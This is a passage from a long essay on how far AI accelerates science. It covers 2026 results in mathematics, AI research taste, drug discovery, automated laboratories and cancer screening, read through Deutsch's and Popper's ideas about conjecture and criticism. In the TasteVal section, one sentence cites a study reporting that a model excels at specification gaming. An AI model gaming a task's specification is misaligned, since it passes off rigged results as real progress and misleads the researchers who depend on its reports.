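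Huang and colleagues found that POPPER judged biological hypotheses about as well as human experts did, in a tenth of the time. It saved time by more quickly analyzing data that other scientists had already collected, so no one had to wait for new experiments. The system can speed up criticism when existing observations are enough, but it can't make new observations.

Popper himself might have objected to the name. The system refutes the statement that there is no effect and then counts the original hypothesis as supported, but Popper said that no evidence could support a hypothesis. In practice, the system could do its arithmetic correctly and still accept the wrong explanation because nobody had thought of the right one. For example, if an infection raises both the activity of the gene and the level of the signal, tests could find them rising together although neither regulates the other.

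### How many experiments a model needs

None of these studies measures how far better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed, and the experiment-rate limit depends on that. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest. It gave models and human experts eight new problems in AI research. They only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU, running one experiment at a time.

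Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much GPU time a model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4. On average, it needed about 17 hours for work that took the best expert 40. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale. So the number of experiments per problem isn't fixed, and on these problems a better thinker needs less experimental time.

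The benefit of extra thinking by the same model was less clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty range included no gain. In these runs, the model often wrote down predictions before seeing the results and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment.

They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. A model that could do this reliably could skip the experiments. Randomness in training limits how accurate the predictions can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess, that the next score will equal the last one, and that limit. If the trend continued, models would close 90 per cent of the gap by 2030.

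The models were still worse than the best human researchers at deciding whether a result meant anything. The best researchers began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

An AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. None of the human experts' submissions had a new component either, so the result is not clear evidence for Deutsch. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little to reward invention, when a good combination of known methods already scores well.

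Results like these go out of date quickly. The efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84, so Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested models on a different task, reducing the time it takes to train a small image classifier. It found that Fable 5 innovated, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

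The quality of the models' final results on TasteVal, regardless of how much computing they used, has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The problems are also unusually quick to score, typically taking less than ten minutes per submission. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

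## AI in mathematics, where no laboratory is needed

Checking a proof doesn't require growing cells or launching a satellite, so slow experiments can't be what keeps a mathematical problem unsolved. The results of 2026 give some idea of what a fast-thinking AI can do when it doesn't have to wait for physical experiments.

Checking proofs used to be slow too. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five fairly easy unsolved problems. The model got three nearly right, and on one of these it disproved their own guess at the answer. Its proofs for the other two looked convincing but had deep flaws that only a detailed examination revealed. Checking the proofs took so much work that Feldman and Karbasi didn't test any other models.

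Mathematicians can now leave most proof checking to Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. AI can translate existing proofs into Lean. In August 2026, a group of agents running Anthropic's Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

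### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers and weather forecasters use them every day. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, is to determine whether a fluid that obeys these equations and starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the answer. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They didn't know which answer to the Navier–Stokes problem was right, so they asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the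 Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the friction within a fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours.

The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and occasionally shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer 88 hours after the first agents had started. The fluid can break down under a smooth outside force, by forming a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer, thinner and faster without limit. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would take a person more than 700 years to read without stopping.

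They started from a good deal of human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who layer infinitely many well-behaved solutions to make one that blows up. By 2023 the pair could do this for the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The remaining difficulty was keeping the force smooth.

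Credit for the last step is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been solving closely related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

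### From a single counterexample to 17 million lines

AI settled several other famous problems in 2026, and the answers varied greatly in how easily people could follow them. Some of the answers were counterexamples. Erdős had expected the number of pairs of points one unit apart to grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and in May OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have many more such pairs. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test from calculus, another set of polynomials can always reverse it. The counterexample is a set of formulas that people can check with algebra, and Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have done so.

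The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture needed a longer argument. It concerns quantum computers that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits. The conjecture implies that if the computer needs to read only a few bits, and its answer varies from string to string, at least one bit noticeably affects the answer. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then the next influential one, and so on until the answer is nearly certain. So a quantum computer can't be exponentially better at such questions on most inputs.

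Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up whose research system runs an unreleased Anthropic model, announced the result on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. By 7 November, four human theorists had written their own account with help from Anthropic's public models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the argument into four main steps and connects each to earlier research.

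Physicists had tested the theory of the strong nuclear force in colliders for decades, but no collider could show whether its equations made mathematical sense. In a proof dated 26 October, OpenAI showed that the equations of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force's carriers, do make sense in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, which asks why the lightest particle in the theory has mass, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

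The longest proof was of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. An unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove this in the summer, but *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model raised the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November, after months of work with Claude, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

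### Propose, score, keep, vary

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is simpler than these systems and makes it easier to see how a machine can combine guessing with fast criticism. One of the problems it has worked on asks how many equal balls can touch another ball of the same size at once. In ordinary space the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows. AlphaEvolve searches for better arrangements like this:

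1. Mathematicians write a scoring program. It takes a list of positions, checks that every ball touches the central one and that no two overlap, and counts them. They also supply a simple program that produces some arrangement to begin with.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
3. A computer runs the changed programs and scores the arrangements they produce.
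4. The system keeps the programs that score well, along with some that work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.
5. The language model varies these programs in turn, and the process repeats.

The AI system AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 balls in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central ball of the same size, one more than the previous record. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert who spent a few months on any one of these problems might have done as well.

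Deutsch objected that evolutionary algorithms need something to score the programs. For the problem of arranging balls without overlap, a few lines of code are enough, but they must be correct. If the scoring code ignores small rounding errors, the search may well find an invalid arrangement in which balls overlap slightly.

Finding many good arrangements doesn't show that a better one is impossible. That takes a proof, and the proof checker Lean gives no partial score for a proof that almost works. One solution is to check the parts separately. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (The Brief, 2026) summarises a system in which a language model proposes strategies and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine of Erdős's open problems.

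### Deutsch on what a proof can do

Deutsch thinks that a mathematical proof can be overturned, though many people believe it cannot. In an interview with Brett Hall and the investor Naval Ravikant, published as *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he said that mathematics differs from other fields in its subject matter, which is necessary truth, and "not in the way we find knowledge". Someone who announces a theorem is conjecturing that it is a necessary truth, and could be wrong. In *The Fabric of Reality* he argues that a proof is a physical process in a brain or a computer, so our confidence in it depends on what we know about how that brain or computer behaves.

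Errors in human proofs support his view. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a gap that took more than a year to repair. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that an earlier attempted proof of the conjecture, which he blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

Lean makes such mistakes far less likely, but it still leaves things to criticise, as the day after Alpöge's announcement showed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

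- The statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one.
- The proof is valid and doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel.

The first check takes human judgement, because a computer can't tell what mathematicians meant. For the last check, several people wrote independent checking programs in different languages. Two of these come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that the usual axioms of set theory are sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The communities then declared full confidence in the result. This confidence is consistent with Deutsch's theory, because people had looked for errors in the proof, the statement and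 the checkers, and found none.

Argument can also overturn what most experts believe, as it did for the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. When the grids double in width and height, the usual school method takes eight times as many steps. Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s that takes only seven times as many. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident that ω is 2, which would reduce the factor to four. In November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, so the best possible factor is about 4.8.

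On Deutsch's reading, the 2026 results came from conjecture and very fast criticism. They are strong evidence against the common summary of his theory, that all knowledge comes from testing ideas against data, because nobody measured anything to discover that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

A defender of the summary could point out that the models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and that OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But what they read about fluids was mostly other people's ideas, and no observation in it could have counted against the theorem. Mathematicians sometimes use computers in a way that looks like experimenting. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder and found a case where the Euler equations seemed to blow up. Hou later helped prove that they do, by accounting for every possible error in the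 calculation. But mathematicians use a simulation like this to learn what the equations imply, which they could in principle work out by careful reasoning.

### A proof that nobody understands

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September, and Tao posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, they see solving problems as a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. In their view, a famous problem serves as a landmark because solving it used to require a new idea, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn it. The medallists fear that determining ever faster whether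 statements are true or false will destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush out solutions without crediting earlier work.

Deutsch's extraterrestrial oracle predicts the result of any experiment without explaining it, and a proof that nobody understands can seem rather similar. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the conjecture that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the results. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the paper with the proof was impossible to read without an AI's help.

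But a proof contains far more than the oracle's answer, because people can study its steps. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis by mid-October. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that within five days a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, had rewritten the proof of the full hypothesis, reducing it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein has used three AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers, though the draft still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. AI is speeding up both proof and understanding, though understanding has so far come more slowly.

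Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects this to continue. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, humans proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the proof is thousands of pages long and no individual can fully absorb it.

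The medallists and Deutsch differ about whose understanding matters. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had already said in June that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, according to a Universiteit Leiden (2026) report on an earlier declaration. For Deutsch, an AGI that understood why a theorem was true would have an explanation as good as anyone's. Lean checks only that the steps are valid, so it can't show whether Claude had such an explanation.

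### Why laboratories may not speed up as much

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the Riemann proof as a warning about much more than mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him saying that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. This is plausible, but a definite test can still take years. Suppose an AI needs a thousand rounds of guessing and checking, each depending on the one before. If each check takes a minute, the checks will take about 17 hours. If each is an animal experiment lasting three months, they will take 250 years. More computers can't shorten the animal experiments' total time unless they help somebody find a different experiment or reduce the number of rounds.

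Mathematicians also choose their premises, and a valid proof covers every case that the premises allow, including cases that nobody has looked at. A biologist doesn't know all the rules that a cell follows, so a successful test of one drug may reveal little about the next. The Navier–Stokes result, for example, rests on the premise that a fluid is perfectly continuous. Real water consists of molecules, which can't move infinitely fast, so the result shows that the equations can stop describing a real fluid, but not what the fluid would do instead.

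Mathematics also differs from laboratory science in its supply of examples. Published proofs record the task itself, as does the code that Reed credits for AI's skill at programming, though the proofs leave out failed attempts. Lean also lets a model practise on new problems without a teacher. Reading about an experiment in a biology paper is no substitute for handling the cells. Even in AI research, where the experiments are computations, agents have struggled with noisy results and abandoned ideas too early, and Lean would not have helped with either problem.

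Theorems can still save experimenters some work by showing in advance that something is impossible. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that people might otherwise have spent years looking for. It probably saves little work, because, as Aaronson says, most researchers in the field already doubted that those speed-ups existed, and the result doesn't change how anyone builds a quantum computer.

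## AI in biology, medicine and materials, where tests are slow

For decades, biologists had to measure a protein's shape experimentally. The usual method is to grow crystals of the protein and scatter X-rays off them, which can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape in minutes from the protein's amino acid sequence. By 2022 it had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

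### The experiments behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses these patterns to predict where every atom sits. It learned to do this from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured and shared in a public archive since 1971. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Brad Ringeisen, director of the Innovative Genomics Institute, credits AlphaFold's success to this carefully curated collection.

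DeepMind also had a fair test to work towards. Applied Symbiotic Intelligence's *Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* describes CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose measured shapes are still secret, then compare each team's predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold won by a huge margin in 2020. The contest works only because experimenters keep measuring new protein shapes.

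AlphaFold therefore saves experiments by drawing on half a century of earlier ones. It is harder to say how many. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, comparing the achievement to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure is about right if a doctoral student would have spent five years on each of 200 million proteins, but nobody would have measured most of them. Laboratories still add more than 10,000 measured shapes to the archive each year, partly because the predictions are less reliable for flexible proteins and those with few known relatives.

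You also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will help a patient. In *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, Ryu argues that slow testing therefore limits what AlphaFold can do for science as a whole. The conclusion is reasonable, but Ryu's formula doesn't support it. The formula multiplies the productivities of four stages of research, so making one stage ten times more productive makes the result ten times larger, however unproductive the other stages are. Amdahl's formula does imply a limit, because it adds up the time each stage takes.

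### Robin's search for an eye drug

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose what to test. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built one of them, called Robin. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, an earlier version of the paper, describe how they used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness:

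1. Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, with a way to test drugs against each. A language model compared the proposals in pairs. The winner concerned cells behind the retina that normally swallow waste from the light-sensing cells, and do this less well in patients.
2. Robin read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might make these cells swallow more, and ranked them.
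3. Researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells real retinal waste, but the laboratory used fluorescent beads because they were easier to get.
4. Robin analysed the results, found that a compound called Y-27632 had worked, and proposed more drugs.
5. Researchers tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports how long Robin took to read the papers. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports how long the whole project took.

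| Stage | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 551 papers | Robin | about 30 minutes |
| Growing the cells for a test | laboratory staff | more than a week |
| Exposing them to a drug and beads | laboratory staff | 4 hours |
| Whole project, including building Robin | everyone | 2.5 months |
| From first version to publication in *Nature* | authors and reviewers | 12 months |

The *Nature* version estimates that Robin cut the thinking in one cycle of discovery from about 900 hours to less than two, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). If so, thinking was the bottleneck, because it would have taken one person more than five months of full-time work, far longer than the cells took to grow. But the estimate includes 540 hours for reading the 551 papers, and a specialist would already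 know some of them and skip most of the others.

The result is promising but modest. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil made the cells swallow 7.5 times as much. In a human analysis of the same data, the figure was only 1.75, and in the *Nature* version it is 1.89. One of the papers Robin read had already shown that Y-27632, a drug in the same class as ripasudil, helps such cells. FutureHouse says that, as far as it knows, nobody had proposed this class for dry macular degeneration. But in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, it said the finding was not yet a "move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's most surprising move. All the experiments used cells in dishes, so they don't show whether ripasudil would save anyone's sight.

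### Co-Scientist and the two-day answer

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google built from its Gemini 2.0 model. Its agents propose hypotheses, look for faults in them, debate them in pairs and combine the winners. This is Popper's cycle of conjecture and criticism, with all the criticism done by argument. The hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the system ran longer. But the ratings come from the system's own debates, so they could rise without the hypotheses getting closer to the truth.

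Human scientists chose which ideas to test and ran the experiments. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, they picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, and three worked on cancer cells in the laboratory. Doctors had already tried one of the three, binimetinib, on patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment, with little success. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence behind them and tested three. One, KIRA6, suppressed a line of leukaemia cells at one-eighteenth of the dose needed to suppress the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. This result held for only one of four leukaemia lines, although Clinical Laboratory International reported it as general. Two of the other lines needed five to ten times the dose that suppressed the comparison cells.

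Co-Scientist also suggested three drugs for liver scarring, and two worked on miniature livers grown from human cells. Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the tests, had chosen two other drugs himself, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that neither helped. In Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics objects that the drugs the system chose were already well known to reduce scarring. If he is right, Co-Scientist, like AlphaFold, spared Peltz some failures by using the results of tests that other people had already run.

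The most famous result concerns pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his colleagues had been thinking about how this DNA spreads for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. They had found experimentally that it reaches new hosts by using the tails of different viruses, but hadn't yet published this when they asked Co-Scientist. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first.

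The researchers knew that Co-Scientist's hypothesis was right only because they had finished the experiments. They had also given the system their own 2023 paper, which already described the DNA taking tails from viruses, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in a reader's comment on the technology site Slashdot. The Slashdot headline, *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025), misleadingly suggests that two days of computation replaced ten years of research. Another laboratory might have avoided years of false leads by starting from Co-Scientist's answer, but would still have had to test it.

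Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote in a *Nature* commentary that the successful hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Both systems ran on models that are now well over a year old, so their successors may do better.

### Five per cent of the work

Blekhman accepts that these tools are powerful but doubts that they will speed up science soon. He points out that a grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Researchers spend many months breeding mice with the right genes, and some diseases appear only once the mice are old. They also wait for ethics committees, reviewers, and lawyers to agree on sharing data. If reading and thinking up hypotheses make up 5 per cent of a project, he says, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

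His best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

The example also shows that people can remove many of these delays. The 5 per cent is an illustration rather than a measurement. It leaves out any experiments that better hypotheses would make unnecessary, such as breeding two strains of mice to test ideas that turn out to be wrong.

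### Laboratories that run overnight

Another way to wait less is to automate the experiments. An OECD account of "robot scientists" describes machines that form a hypothesis, design and run a test, revise the probability of each hypothesis, and start again. The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes new materials such as those for batteries, works like this:

1. Software proposes a recipe for a material, including which powders to mix and how long to bake them.
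2. Robots mix the powders and put them in a furnace.
3. An instrument scatters X-rays off the product, and software infers from the pattern what the robots have made.
4. An AI agent uses the result to choose the next recipe.
5. If a rack jams or a powder runs out, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed and try to fix it.

According to Scientific American, the A-Lab now runs these cycles about 100 times faster than a human researcher. But the software that interprets its tests can make mistakes. In 2023 the lab's builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that it had made no new materials. In many cases the software had predicted a crystal with two metals in separate, regular positions, but the robots had probably made a known material in which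 the same metals share those positions at random. The two can produce very similar X-ray patterns. *Nature* later published a correction to the paper.

More recently, OpenAI connected one of its models to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that in two months the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and brought the cost about 40 per cent below a benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. The model could analyse a batch of results and propose new experiments in the time a person takes to fetch a coffee and log in, so the laboratory work must have taken most of the two months.

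This success came from doing more tests. The robots ran many mixtures side by side, but each round had to wait for the one before. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, thinks this kind of brute-force testing will produce slightly better drugs but no breakthroughs, because most discoveries that win Nobel Prizes "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". Beam has an interest in saying so, because his company is building AI for scientific reasoning, but Deutsch would probably agree with him.

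### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

AI appears to have shortened the work that comes before clinical trials. ITIF cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 15 AI-assisted drugs that had reached trials. Five of the 15 got there in less than four years, compared with a historical average of five to six. In March 2026 the drug company Roche said AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 per cent faster.

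The trials take much longer. The table below uses averages for drugs of all kinds that BIO, an American industry association, published in 2021. The last column comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which counted the results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023.

| Stage | Average length | Drugs that pass | AI-discovered drugs that passed |
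|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: is it safe? | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 58% | too few to judge |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% | too few to judge |

An average drug therefore spends about five and a half years in the laboratory and ten and a half in trials and review. If AI halved the laboratory stage, the total would fall from 16 years to a little over 13, making development only 1.2 times faster.

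Better success rates could make more difference. At the usual rates, about 13 drugs enter trials for each one that regulators approve. If AI-discovered drugs kept up their early record in the first two phases and did as well as other drugs after that, the number would fall to five or six. Companies could then get more than twice as many approved drugs from the same number entering trials, although each drug would take just as long to test.

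The early record of AI-discovered drugs is uneven. They did very well in Phase I, which mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as expected in the body. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether the explanation of the disease is right, for example whether blocking a certain protein helps patients. Four out of ten succeeded in Phase II, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, so the drugs could easily be no better than average. AI may so far have become better at designing molecules than at explaining diseases.

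Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, took longer to test than to design. AI helped choose its target, a protein involved in scarring of the lungs, and design the molecule. The company had a candidate after about 18 months, then needed nearly four more years to get results from a phase II trial in 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks while those on a placebo lost a little, but larger and longer trials still have to confirm this.

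### Waiting for cancers to appear

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows why some results can't come early even when the AI does its work in seconds. About 106,000 women had mammograms between 2021 and 2022. Half received the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every image. For the other half, an AI system first scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the images with the highest risk score, and one read the rest.

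Kristina Lång and colleagues could count readings straight away, and they reported in 2023, from the first 80,000 women, that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. They could also soon count the cancers detected. Radiologists found 338 with AI and 262 without it.

But these numbers don't include the cancers the radiologists missed. To count those, the researchers had to follow the women for two years and record who received a diagnosis between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening had therefore caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5 per cent) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8 per cent) without it. False alarms were no more common with AI.

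Most of that improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. Some of the 76 may be slow-growing cancers that would have shown up years later or never caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many of them there are, and whether fewer women die.

The fall from 93 to 82, about 12 per cent, was not statistically significant. A trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a difference that small. Making the AI much faster wouldn't reduce that number. A much better AI might have a larger effect, which researchers could detect with far fewer women.

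### Too many results to criticise

In *Could AI slow science?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that producing more results may not help at all. They note that the number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed. For example, 90 per cent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with only 50 per cent in 2015.

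Narayanan and Kapoor think science is short of people who can examine results properly. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when too many are published they concentrate on the famous ones, and new ideas go unnoticed. Errors also survive. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and that a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found none that were clinically useful. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

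They also fear that AI will keep bad theories in use by making them predict well, much as astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could always add another epicycle. Deutsch makes the same criticism of theories that are easy to vary.

The evidence of a slowdown is disputable because nobody has a good measure of progress. One popular measure is based on whether later papers that cite a discovery also cite the work it built on, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it doesn't count AlphaFold as a disruptive advance. The worry that AI narrows what scientists study has better support. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research finding that scientists who use AI publish more and win promotion sooner, but concentrate on a smaller set of popular questions. This is a correlation, and the explanation may be that ambitious scientists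 adopted AI first.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the essay discusses systems much like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it criticises are making predictions about very different future systems. The objection is fair and matters for the main argument, because the shortage Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from the limits of human attention. Robin read 551 papers in half an hour, and AI could in principle check every published paper for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such tools could help if journals and funders gave people a reason to use them.

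Automated checking would have to become more reliable first. Robin's analysis made ripasudil look several times more effective than the human analysis did, and the A-Lab's software misidentified known materials as new. In both cases, people found the discrepancy by rechecking data the machines had already analysed.
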